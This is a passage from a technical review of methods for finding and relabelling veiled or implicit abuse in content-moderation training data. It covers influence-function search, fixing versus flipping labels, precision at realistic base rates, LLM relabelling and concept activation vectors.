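Han and Tsvetkov repeated the search five times with only 20 probes. The gradient product found an average of 289 veiled offences in the top 500 and 962 in the top 2,000, practically the same as with 100 probes. The 95% confidence intervals were about four posts either way. For the embedding product, which depends entirely on similarity to the probes, the interval at 2,000 was ten times as wide. This also suggests that the gradient product was not mainly finding posts like the probes, because its results should then have varied more with the choice of probes.

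This is good news for anyone with few known examples, but less so for anyone looking for coded misogyny in particular. Han and Tsvetkov show results for only one probe, a claim that "the only thing that matters" in choosing a wife is her chastity. The top post by gradient product was a homophobic slight, whose writer claims to love someone but to "prefer the straight part of you to the gay part". The top post by training loss, which ranks posts the same way for every probe, was a racist joke. The embedding product's top post was closest to the subject, but it was a harmless question about whether misandry can count as sexual harassment. Only the influence function found misogyny, and it was the openly hostile sexual remark mentioned earlier. One probe proves little, but a researcher collecting coded misogyny would have to sort the results by target afterwards.

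Han and Tsvetkov write in their abstract that the method uses a handful of probes to find "orders of magnitude more disguised offenses". With 100 probes, the gradient product's best total is 961, or 9.6 per probe, which is just under one order of magnitude. With 20 probes, the ratio is 48 per probe, which is closer to the claim but still less than two orders of magnitude. Both ratios also credit the probes with the 400 veiled offences that a random choice would have found and the 775 that training loss found.

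### When veiled offences are rarer

Veiled offences made up a fifth of the posts that Han and Tsvetkov searched, compared with 3% on the Reddit gender forums that Breitfeller and colleagues studied. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic in any form.

The results give a rough estimate of how the search would perform if veiled offences were rarer. The 500 posts ranked highest by the gradient product included 290 of the 2,000 veiled offences (14.5%) and 210 of the 8,000 harmless posts (2.6%). If those shares stayed the same in a pool of 200,000 posts, of which one in 200 was a veiled offence, the search would select 145 veiled offences and about 5,200 harmless posts. Only 2.7% of the selected posts would be veiled offences, compared with 58% in the experiment.

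The method would still save a lot of work. A reader would find one veiled offence in every 37 posts instead of one in every 200. Collecting 1,000 of them would mean reading about 37,000 posts rather than 200,000, though the method would need a pool of nearly 1.4 million posts to search.

It is hard to predict whether the shares would stay the same. With fewer veiled offences in its training data, the student would be less likely to learn that such posts are harmless, so each one might conflict more with its label and be easier to find. But related experiments on larger models are discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with various numbers of harmless ones, then tried to trace the models' harmful answers back to the harmful examples. For Llama 2, a gradient product ranked a harmful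 example first 95% of the time when half the data was harmful, 29% when a quarter was, and 0.1% when 8% was.

The last figure is much worse than the 8% expected by chance. Some harmless examples evidently ranked first for almost every harmful answer. In one case, the gradient product traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, a method similar to Han and Tsvetkov's embedding product, was correct about 98% of the time at all three rates.

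*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, a more realistic rate, and used a few known cases to search for them. It scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score less than 0.01. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient product scored 0.37 and representation similarity scored 0.99.

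They then added harmless examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as a harmful request followed by a polite refusal. The gradient product's score fell to 0.23 and representation similarity's to 0.59. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The search methods had partly been matching style and subject, and they confused the refusals with the unsafe answers.

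This probably explains why the embedding product was the weakest method for Han and Tsvetkov and one of the strongest in the later studies. Many of the harmless posts in Han and Tsvetkov's pool resembled the abusive ones, since they came from the same corpus and often concerned the same groups. Their student had also learned to give both kinds of post the same label, so its training did little to separate their representations. A search for coded misogyny would face the same problem, because women's accounts of sexism and arguments against it use much of the same vocabulary. Neither Li and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues tested veiled abuse, so these studies don't show which method would find it best when it occurs at a realistic rate.

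### Whether the influence estimates are accurate

Counting the veiled offences near the top of a ranking shows whether the ranking is useful, but not whether the top posts caused the student's mistakes. To check that, a researcher has to remove those posts, retrain the student and see what changes.

Influence functions pass this test in simple models. The method assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits, where these conditions hold. They also tried a neural network that met neither condition, adding a constant called damping to keep the calculation stable. The correlation was still 0.86, though the network was small, with only 2,616 parameters.

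Influence functions have given less accurate estimates for larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for shallow image classifiers and often wrong ones for deep and wide classifiers. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) that the reason was still unclear. Han and Tsvetkov's BERT student is deep, and they too needed damping. They chose the amount of damping so that the calculation would converge in a reasonable time, which doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

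Yeh and colleagues tested the gradient product on toxicity. They trained a small BERT classifier on 50,000 comments and picked 40 test comments. For each, they removed between 10 and 100 of the training comments that most supported its correct label, then retrained the model ten times. When they chose the comments to remove using gradients from the final layer, a common shortcut, the model's prediction for the correct label fell by an average of only 0.013. The final layer relies on features that many comments share, so their gradients are similar and large influences cancel out.

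Gradients from the first layer, which holds an embedding for each word, worked much better, with an average fall of 0.100, but they rely heavily on shared words. In one example, the word "lazy" accounted for 7.6 of the total influence of 9.2 between a training comment and a test comment. When Yeh and colleagues allowed only training comments that shared little vocabulary with the test comment, the average fall was 0.018, still better than the final layer's 0.006. Veiled offences that express the same idea in different words would therefore be harder to connect.

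Another problem with TracIn's formula is that it assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models, including BERT, are trained with a variant of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and carries over momentum from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They left individual examples out of a training step, reran the rest of training, and compared the true effects with the estimates using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

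At the learning rate Han and Tsvetkov used for their student, a formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.43 with the true effects for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Correcting for the optimiser raised the correlation to about 0.83. The correction worked less well for a Llama model with a billion parameters, where the corrected correlation was between 0.28 and 0.67, depending on the learning rate. The formula is a more thorough relative of TracIn, so these figures may not apply to TracIn exactly.

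Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the most controlled test of whether influential examples have the property a researcher is looking for. They trained small language models with and without sentences that contained a grammatical pattern, such as "himself" referring back to "the boy". They kept only the test cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, so the ability must have come from those sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern.

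The share ranged from 86% for the easiest pattern to 30% for words like "himself", even in their largest model. Many of the other sentences were related in some way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to complete "the boy hurt himself". Of the three methods they tested, plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For "himself", a simple keyword search got a perfect score, beating all three.

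A homophobic slight retrieved by a misogynistic probe may be a similar near miss. Both posts demean a group without using a slur, and the student may have learned to classify the probe as harmless partly from the homophobic post. Retraining without that post would test this, although removing one post out of 12,000 would probably change very little.

Other researchers have tried to make this method more precise. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) also starts from a few known cases, which could come from user reports, and finds that plain gradient similarity often works poorly when the unsafe texts are long. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) finds that standard influence scores are bad at locating toxic training text, partly because they give high scores to documents full of punctuation and common words. It therefore subtracts the average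 gradient for harmless examples from the average gradient for toxic ones, so that whatever the two sets share cancels out.

The same subtraction might make a search for coded misogyny more specific. A researcher could use women's accounts of sexism as the harmless set, so that posts would not rank highly just for mentioning women or discrimination. None of these studies has tried this.

Unreliable influence estimates can still help find hidden examples. Han and Tsvetkov measured their yields by checking the ranking against labels that people had already given the posts, so the yields hold even if the estimates are inaccurate. A moderator who reads every suggested post will lose time on the harmless ones but need not mislabel them. Letting a program change the labels without anyone reading the posts is much riskier, since even the best list of 500 contained 210 harmless ones.

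## Relabelling the found examples and retraining

A ranked list of suspected posts improves a classifier only if it is used to change the training data. Han and Tsvetkov tried two ways of doing this, "fix" and "flip". In "fix", people read the top k posts and change the label from "harmless" to "toxic" only for those that are veiled offences. In "flip", a program changes the label on all k posts without anyone reading them. Both methods then retrain the student on the new labels.

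The relabelling step goes back to Koh and Liang, who reversed the labels of a random tenth of the training emails in a spam dataset. They then simulated an expert who checks the emails in order of influence and corrects the wrong labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going in order of training loss or at random. Random errors are easier to handle, though, because a mislabelled email usually has many similar emails with the right label. In Han and Tsvetkov's training set, every veiled offence had the wrong label, so the errors were consistent with one another.

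Han and Tsvetkov also tried the cruder method, flipping, because it needs no human labour and because crowdworkers' judgements of veiled toxicity are not always trustworthy. But flipping doesn't really avoid the second problem, since the probes and the test labels also came from crowdworkers.

The relabelling was also simulated. The researchers restored the labels that crowdworkers had originally given, without having anyone reread the posts, so the results show what reviewers would achieve if they always agreed with those crowdworkers. Real reviewers would sometimes disagree. Among the veiled posts with more than one annotation, 12.6% lacked full agreement that the post was offensive.

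### What retraining achieved

These are the results for the gradient product, the best of the four ranking methods. The last row shows the results for a student trained with every label correct.

| Training labels | Veiled offences flagged | Harmless posts passed | Overt offences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Fix top 500 | 10.4% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Flip top 500 | 14.6% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
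| Fix top 2,000 | 37.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Flip top 2,000 | 51.1% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| All correct | 76.0% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Flipping and fixing both caught far more veiled offences than the original student did, and neither made it worse at detecting overt abuse. With 2,000 posts, flipping caught 13.6 percentage points more of the veiled offences than fixing did, but it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the harmless posts, compared with 2.4% for fixing.

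The improvement was roughly proportional to the number of errors corrected. The search had found 961 of the 2,000 mislabelled offences, or 48%, and correcting those produced 49% of the improvement from correcting all 2,000. The list ranked by training loss found 39% of the offences, and correcting those produced 34% of the improvement. So the search seems to help mainly by finding many errors, and there is little sign that the errors it finds are especially important. Han and Tsvetkov did not retrain on a random set of 961 corrected offences, which would have settled the question.

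After flipping, the student got much better at catching veiled offences, but this improvement is harder to explain. Flipping corrected 961 labels and made 1,039 correct ones wrong. Another 1,039 veiled offences ranked lower on the list and kept their wrong labels, so the training set ended up with 2,078 errors, slightly more than the 2,000 it started with.

This is because the new errors pushed the student's scores up, which was useful for catching veiled offences. By the cross-entropy formula given earlier, if the student could not tell the top 2,000 posts apart at all, fixing would push their scores towards the share labelled toxic, 961/2,000 or 0.48, just below the usual threshold of 0.5. Flipping would push them towards 1. The student can partly tell the posts apart, but the same pressure applies, so flipping moves more of the veiled offences over the threshold, along with many harmless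 posts.

This also means that some of flipping's advantage may come from making the student more likely to flag any post. A developer can do that by lowering the threshold, without corrupting any labels. Han and Tsvetkov report results at only one threshold, so their figures don't show whether the flipped student is any better at ranking posts. The table allows one comparison at an equal false-alarm rate. Flipping the top 500 and fixing the top 2,000 both left 2.4% of harmless posts wrongly flagged, but flipping caught 14.6% of the veiled offences and fixing caught 37.5%.

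Flipping also depends on how many of the listed examples are actually mislabelled, which varies a lot between datasets. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reversed a fifth of the labels in two sets of images, then looked at the ten training examples that had done most to cause a particular mistake. All ten had reversed labels in the set of handwritten digits, but only three did in the set of chest scans, where flipping all ten would have corrected three labels and spoiled seven. Some of those seven were just unusual-looking scans.

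### At realistic rates

Han and Tsvetkov's test set contained equal numbers of veiled, harmless and overt posts, a mix very different from ordinary traffic. If 5% of posts on a real site were veiled offences, and overt abuse is left out of the calculation, 10,000 posts would include 500 veiled offences and 9,500 harmless posts. The fixed student would catch 37.5% of the veiled offences, about 188, and wrongly flag 2.4% of the harmless posts, or 228. Its precision would be 188/(188 + 228), or about 45%.

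| Training labels | Caught, at 5% | False alarms, at 5% | Precision, at 5% | Caught, at 1% | False alarms, at 1% | Precision, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix top 2,000 | 188 | 228 | 45% | 38 | 238 | 14% |
| Flip top 2,000 | 256 | 1,178 | 18% | 51 | 1,228 | 4% |
| All correct | 380 | 494 | 43% | 76 | 515 | 13% |

Switching from fixing to flipping adds about 14 false alarms for each extra offence caught when the offence rate is 5%, and about 73 when it is 1%. Correcting all the labels is a much better trade-off, because it catches twice as many offences as fixing the top 2,000 with almost the same precision.

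For a general platform, even 1% may be too high. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that hateful tweets, open or veiled, made up an average of 0.7% of random samples from twelve languages and countries. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) classed 27 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts as unsafe, but that count covers all kinds of harm, including harmful images.

The calculation assumes that the test posts resemble real traffic, but real posts could be easier or harder to classify. The harmless test posts often concerned the same groups as the abuse, whereas most real posts are about other things and should be easier to recognise as harmless. But Han and Tsvetkov kept only harmless posts with low Perspective scores, which excluded friendly swearing and other innocent posts that look toxic. Posts that merely look abusive can cause false positives in practice.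 Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive but not hateful tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best hate classifiers scored highest in each sample. Recall would probably also fall on veiled offences from other sources.

These figures are also subject to sampling error. The fixed student's false-alarm rate of 2.4% is 24 posts out of 1,000, and another sample could easily have produced between 16 and 35. At a 5% base rate, that alone puts its precision between about 36% and 55%. Sampling error is much too small to explain the gap between fixing and flipping.

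At a precision of 4%, deleting flagged posts automatically would be indefensible, since 24 of every 25 would be harmless. Sending them to moderators would be expensive. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a tenth of one day's English tweets is 5.1 million. At a 1% rate, the flipped student would flag about 6.5 million posts from the full day and the fixed student about 1.4 million. At the earlier figure of 100 tweets an hour, moderators would need roughly 8,200 eight-hour shifts to read the flipped student's flagged posts and 1,750 to read the fixed student's.

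Flipping saves little labour by comparison. Three annotators could read the top 2,000 posts for $240 at 4 cents per post each, or $1,200 at 20 cents. They could read all 10,000 posts in Han and Tsvetkov's pool for between $1,200 and $6,000, and the student could then train on correct labels throughout. A search is only worthwhile when the pool is too large to read, and flipping would do the most damage in pools that large. In the earlier example of 200,000 posts, flipping the selected posts would create 36 wrong labels for every one it corrected.

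### Who gets flagged by mistake

Flipping relabelled 1,039 harmless posts as toxic. The gradient product favours posts that the student already tended to score as toxic, so retraining on the flipped labels makes it more likely to flag the harmless posts that look most like abuse. These probably include many posts in which people describe abuse or argue against it.

Fixing does not automatically protect them either, because a reviewer who follows the crowdworkers would label the complaint about the bank teller toxic, and the student would learn to flag a victim's account of an insult.

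Gunturi and colleagues found that posts committing racial microaggressions and posts recalling them share themes such as appearance and criminality, and that both use first-person pronouns and out-group language. These similarities can confuse both moderators and software, which helps explain why such mistakes are common.

People who argue against hate face a related problem because they often have to quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and on experts' replies to them. One reply explains that the charge of Jewish greed "arises from medieval stereotypes". Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the best model tested, flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the statements. These figures are rough, with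 margins of error between five and nine points. Errors fell when the prompt explained the difference between using an expression and mentioning it.

False alarms of this kind do more harm than wrongly deleting a joke. A woman who posts about a sexist remark may have her post removed while the remark itself stays up, because even the flipped student misses almost half of the veiled offences. Posts like hers are a small share of harmless posts, so they have little effect on the overall false-alarm rate. A developer would need to measure the rate on them separately, but Han and Tsvetkov's test set has no category for them.

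Reviewers could avoid many of these errors by asking whether a message is sexist in itself, reports sexism or condemns it. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) describes a scheme from a sexism-detection competition that calls these messages direct, reported and judgmental. The paper's example of a reported message is about a teacher whose pupil "could not believe he'd lost a race against a girl". Reviewers who used these categories could relabel only the direct messages as toxic. Flipping cannot make this distinction because nobody has read the posts.

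### Using a language model as the reviewer

A developer with too many suspect examples for people to read could use a language model to review them instead. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) tried this on four existing datasets of harmful speech. They wanted to reuse them to train classifiers for implicit hate, which has far fewer datasets of its own.

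They first checked whether the datasets contained any. They counted the harmful posts that used none of about 1,800 offensive terms. These made up 72% of the harmful posts in the Waseem dataset, 36% in Founta, 21% in HateXplain and 14% in Davidson, the keyword-based dataset of about 25,000 tweets described earlier. The figures depend on the list. Wiegand and colleagues' list of abusive words gave 56% for Waseem and 24% for Founta.

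Instead of a probing set made up only of veiled offences, they used 500 "trusted samples", half harmful and half harmless, which GPT-4o and two human experts created together. Many of the harmless samples closely resemble harmful ones in structure and tone. The search works as follows:

1. Train a BERT classifier on one of the datasets and test it on the trusted samples.
2. For each sample it gets wrong, find the training posts that carry the same wrong label and have the most similar embeddings. They took the top 10, or the top 20 for Founta.
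3. Remove these posts, train the classifier again and repeat.

They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is the embedding product divided by the lengths of both. The embedding product was the weakest of Han and Tsvetkov's four methods. But this search can also find the causes of false alarms, because a harmless sample that the classifier wrongly flags leads back to training posts labelled harmful.

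They then compared three ways of handling the selected posts. The first dropped them, the second had GPT-4o relabel them, and the third added to the relabelled posts versions that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, had rewritten to make the hate implicit. They had first tried rewriting all 51,000 harmful posts, which took about 136 hours, but BERT could not learn from the result.

Each test used posts from a dataset the classifier had not trained on. Three of the test sets, Latent Hatred and the smaller OLID_IH and THOS_IH, cover implicit hate. Each result is an average over five samples of 500 implicitly hateful posts and 500 others. The last four columns below show averages over these three test sets.

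| Training dataset | Posts selected | Original | Dropped | Relabelled | Relabelled and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 8,343 of 16,907 | 0.456 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Davidson | 1,434 of 24,783 | 0.498 | 0.527 | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| Founta | 12,770 of 45,982 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
| HateXplain | 2,328 of 20,148 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.566 |

Almohaimeed and colleagues call these scores F1, but they can't be F1 in the usual sense. The original Waseem classifier caught only 6.4% of the implicit hate in Latent Hatred, so its F1 for that class can be at most 0.12 and its macro-F1 at most 0.40, but its reported score is 0.512. The scores are consistent with accuracy. If they are accuracies, guessing would score 0.5, and none of the averages is much better than that.

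The paper's headline gain of 12.9 points matches its largest single improvement, for a classifier trained on Waseem and tested on THOS_IH, whose score rose from 0.355 to 0.484. That improvement came from dropping the selected posts, not from relabelling them. Over all twelve combinations of training and test set, the average gain was 4.4 points for dropping, 4.4 for relabelling and 4.5 for relabelling with rewriting. On average, GPT-4o's new labels therefore added almost nothing to the gain from dropping the posts. On the other general datasets, relabelling lowered the score by an average of two points.

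Almohaimeed and colleagues give more weight to recall in the implicit-hate tests because the test sets count openly hateful posts as negatives, which lowers a classifier's accuracy when it correctly flags them. That is a fair objection to the accuracy figures, but recall ignores false alarms. The Davidson classifier's recall on Latent Hatred rose from 60% to 80% after relabelling. If the scores are accuracy, its false-alarm rate also rose, from 47% to 59%. Explicitly hateful tweets can't account for most of these false alarms, because they make up only about one in 15 of the tweets outside Latent Hatred's implicit class.

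The scores may also be somewhat too high. Almohaimeed and colleagues chose by hand how many rounds of removal to use, from three for Davidson to 16 for Waseem, and reported the best of 20 training epochs. If they based these choices on the test results, the classifier would probably do worse on new posts.

### Correction or second opinion

GPT-4o was used in preparing the trusted samples as well as in the relabelling, so its judgements of harm influenced both which posts were flagged and how they were relabelled. In a further experiment, Almohaimeed and colleagues also used it to relabel posts in the general test sets. Scores rose in 11 of 12 cases compared with relabelling the training posts alone. The researchers suggest that relabelling may have removed noise from some of the datasets. But scores would also rise if GPT-4o had a consistent bias, because the classifier would learn that bias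 in training and then be tested against labels that shared it.

GPT-4o's new label is a correction if the crowdworker missed the post's meaning, but only a second opinion if the crowdworker understood the post and judged it differently. People who haven't seen either label could check a sample of the changes to find out which is more common. Almohaimeed and colleagues do not report such a check, although they acknowledge that language models are less accurate than human experts on implicit hate.

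In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2's labels with crowdworkers' labels for German TikTok comments about immigration. Both judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed the group negatively. The crowdworkers agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. When GPT-5.2 answered a single general question instead, the crowdworkers agreed with 49%. Their majority view was a reasonable standard, since an independent expert agreed with it on 88% of a sample.

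Machine labels can still be good training data. In the same study, three of four encoders did better when trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 than on 3,800 human ones, even when tested against human labels, and the machine labels cost a tenth as much. However, the classifiers trained on machine labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A site that asks moderators to check only low-confidence cases would therefore miss a larger share of the errors after training on machine labels.

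The choice of model also affects the new labels. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven moderation systems the same sentences about 125 groups and found systematic differences in their thresholds for hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about gender, race and sexual orientation than about class or education. That is mildly encouraging for work on misogyny, but the sentences combined a group with an openly hateful phrase, so the study provides little evidence about veiled abuse. Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) compared 17 language models on Bangla hate speech and found some smaller ones more consistent than larger ones.

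Human labels also depend on who gives them. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) asked 16,221 Americans which comments a platform should remove, to compare how different groups judged the same text. It argues that when some groups are under-represented among the people who supply such judgements, moderation protects them less well from comments they consider toxic. Using a language model still requires deciding whose judgement should count, because its training and prompt favour some answers over others.

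When a language model disagrees with an existing label, that is a good reason for a person to read the post. This would leave fewer posts to check and keep the decision with a reviewer, who can judge whether the writer is insulting someone or describing an insult. It would also make sense to keep the old label alongside the new one, so that later researchers can undo changes they disagree with.

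## Choosing training examples by concept and passing the concept to a student

Relabelling can only correct examples already in the training set. When a new kind of abuse appears, a developer has to add examples of it. Someone has to label them, so it helps to know which posts would improve the classifier most.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought new vocabulary and a wave of hostility towards Asian people that older classifiers had never been trained on. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Isar Nejadgholi, Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko used this as a test case to develop a way of choosing posts by how openly abusive they are according to a given classifier. Two years later, other researchers tried to pass the concept of implicit hate from a teacher model to a student model.

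### An old kind of abuse and a new one

Both projects start with Wikipedia Toxicity, a collection of pre-pandemic comments labelled toxic or normal. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko trained a classifier on 43,737 of these comments using RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, then tested it on two sets of pandemic tweets.

The first set is East-Asian Prejudice, by Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*. It has 20,000 tweets from early 2020, half of them chosen at random from tweets with hashtags about the virus and East Asia. Each tweet in the other half contained at least one of 97 hashtags that an annotator had marked as negative towards East Asia. Annotators labelled 19.5% of the tweets hostile and 7.2% critical. They found these two classes hard to separate, and average agreement (kappa) was 0.53 for hostility and 0.27 for criticism.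 "The CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" counts as criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, but "It's just like the CCP to hide information relevant to coronavirus" counts as hostility, because it presents dishonesty as the party's nature.

He, Ziems and colleagues (2020) introduced the second set, COVID-HATE, in *Racism is a Virus*. They collected tweets by keyword and labelled a sample as hate, counterspeech or neutral. The version used here has 2,319 tweets, 43% of them hateful.

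Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko counted abuse as explicit if readers could recognise it without knowing about the pandemic. 85% of the abuse in COVID-HATE was explicit, compared with 8% in the part of East-Asian Prejudice they checked. The table shows F1 for the abusive class only. Founta is the Twitter dataset described earlier.

| Training data | F1 on East-Asian Prejudice (mostly implicit) | F1 on COVID-HATE (mostly explicit) |
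|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Toxicity | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia Toxicity, openly abusive examples only | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Founta | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.62 | – |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The gap between 0.27 and 0.69 exists partly because abuse is more than twice as common in COVID-HATE as in East-Asian Prejudice, which raises precision. Recall doesn't depend on how common abuse is, and it differed just as sharply, with the Wikipedia classifier catching 78% of the abuse in COVID-HATE and 21% in East-Asian Prejudice.

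The researchers conclude that older classifiers can handle new explicit abuse but not new implicit abuse. However, much of the Wikipedia classifier's difficulty may have come from new words and a new subject rather than from implicitness. A classifier trained on only 2,319 tweets, whose abuse was mostly explicit, scored 0.62 on the mostly implicit set (fourth row of the table). It had few implicit examples to learn from, but half of the 100 most frequent words in the two sets' abusive tweets were the same, including "wuhanvirus" and "chinavirus".

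### Concepts as directions

The researchers adapted a method from image recognition to find out what a classifier responds to. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. The network has no label for stripes, so a user collects pictures of striped things, runs them through the network and finds the direction in its internal representation that separates them from random pictures. This direction is called the concept activation vector. If moving a picture's representation slightly in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", the network is sensitive to stripes.

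For text, a concept is a set of example posts. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko chose 100 tweets for each concept and averaged the embeddings r of five of them, drawn at random:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

The next step uses the directional derivative, which measures how fast the classifier's output changes as a tweet's embedding moves towards v. If h is the total that the classifier computes before squeezing it into a score between 0 and 1, the derivative for a tweet x is

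S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

A positive S(x) means that a small step towards the concept makes the tweet look more abusive to the classifier. The sensitivity score is the share of tweets for which S(x) is positive:

sensitivity = (number of tweets with S(x) > 0) / (number of tweets)

They calculated it on 2,000 random tweets, repeated this for 1,000 different draws of five examples, and took the average.

Suppose three openly abusive examples have the embeddings (4, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1), which average to (3, 1), and a veiled example has the embedding (0, 4). Replacing the third open example with the veiled one, as in the last column of the table, changes the average to (2, 2).

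| Tweet | Gradient of h | S towards open abuse (3, 1) | S towards veiled abuse (0, 4) | S towards the mixture (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.2) | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| C | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| Sensitivity | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

This imaginary classifier is fully sensitive to open abuse and not at all to veiled abuse, and the real Wikipedia classifier was very similar.

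| Training data | Open anti-Asian abuse | Implied abuse from East-Asian Prejudice | Implied abuse from COVID-HATE | General hate from before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Wikipedia, openly abusive only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Founta | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| COVID-HATE | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

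The Wikipedia classifier's score of 0.00 means that it treated implied anti-Asian abuse as no more abusive than random tweets. Kim and colleagues find a concept's direction by training a small classifier to separate the concept's examples from random ones, then test whether the resulting sensitivity differs from 0.5. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko tried this on text, but the results depended so heavily on which random tweets they used that the researchers could not reproduce them. They switched to plain averages, which were more stable. A "concept" made of random tweets then scored 0.00, probably because an average keeps whatever all tweets have in common, and most tweets are harmless.

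The scores do not fully explain which classifiers generalise. The classifier trained on COVID-HATE had an F1 of 0.62 on East-Asian Prejudice, even though its sensitivity to the implied abuse in that dataset was only 0.35, which the researchers do not count as significantly different from the random concept. The classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice learned one kind of implied abuse, but this did not teach it to recognise general hate, to which it had no measurable sensitivity.

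A high score can also mean that a classifier relies on a concept so heavily that it ignores the context, as Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*. They tested three public classifiers on 140 hateful sentences that described a group as disgusting or vile, and 140 that objected to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [a group] disgusting." For most thresholds, all three classifiers flagged the majority of both kinds. TweetEval performed worst and barely separated the two kinds.

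The original sensitivity score counts only whether each S(x) is positive, so it does not measure how strong this reliance is. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which sums the positive values of S(x) and divides by the number of tweets. In the example above, tweets A, B and C give open abuse a score of (1.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3, or 0.8. A developer who wants a classifier to notice coded misogyny would need both measures. The developer would also need to test the classifier on posts in which women report coded misogyny, because a classifier that reacts strongly to the concept may flag those too.

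### The degree of explicitness

Sensitivity describes how a classifier treats a concept, but a developer choosing training examples needs a number for each post. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko get one by adding the post to a concept whose score they already know.

The Wikipedia classifier's sensitivity to open abuse is close to 1. For each new post, they average its embedding with those of two openly abusive examples and recalculate the sensitivity, repeating this with many random pairs:

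v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

If the new post is openly abusive too, the average hardly changes direction and the sensitivity stays near 1. If the classifier doesn't detect the post as abusive, the average changes direction more and the sensitivity falls. The resulting number is the post's degree of explicitness. In the small example, it is 1.00 for the open post (3, 1) and 0.33 for the veiled post (0, 4).

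On the abusive tweets from the pandemic, this measure separated implicit from explicit abuse, while the classifier's confidence did not. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems, because confidence is the distance between a score and the threshold. A veiled insult scored at 0.02 and an open one scored at 0.98 therefore get the same confidence. The abuse score itself would probably have separated the two kinds of abuse.

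In fact, the degree of explicitness may be little more than the abuse score in another form. The derivative for the mixed average splits into three parts:

S(x) = (∇h(x) · r₁ + ∇h(x) · r₂ + ∇h(x) · r_new) / 3

If h were a simple weighted sum, as in the classifier described at the start, its gradient would be the list of weights w, the same for every post. The last term would then be w · r_new, the new post's total without the constant b, so posts would rank in exactly the order of their abuse scores. RoBERTa's final layers may not be that simple, but the researchers' own check also suggests that the degree of explicitness tracks the abuse score. The classifier treated both harmless and hostile posts as harmless when the degree was low, and flagged both as abusive when it was high.

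So a low value shows only that the classifier treats a post as harmless. The post could be a coded insult or a remark about the weather, so someone still has to label it.

### Adding the least explicit posts

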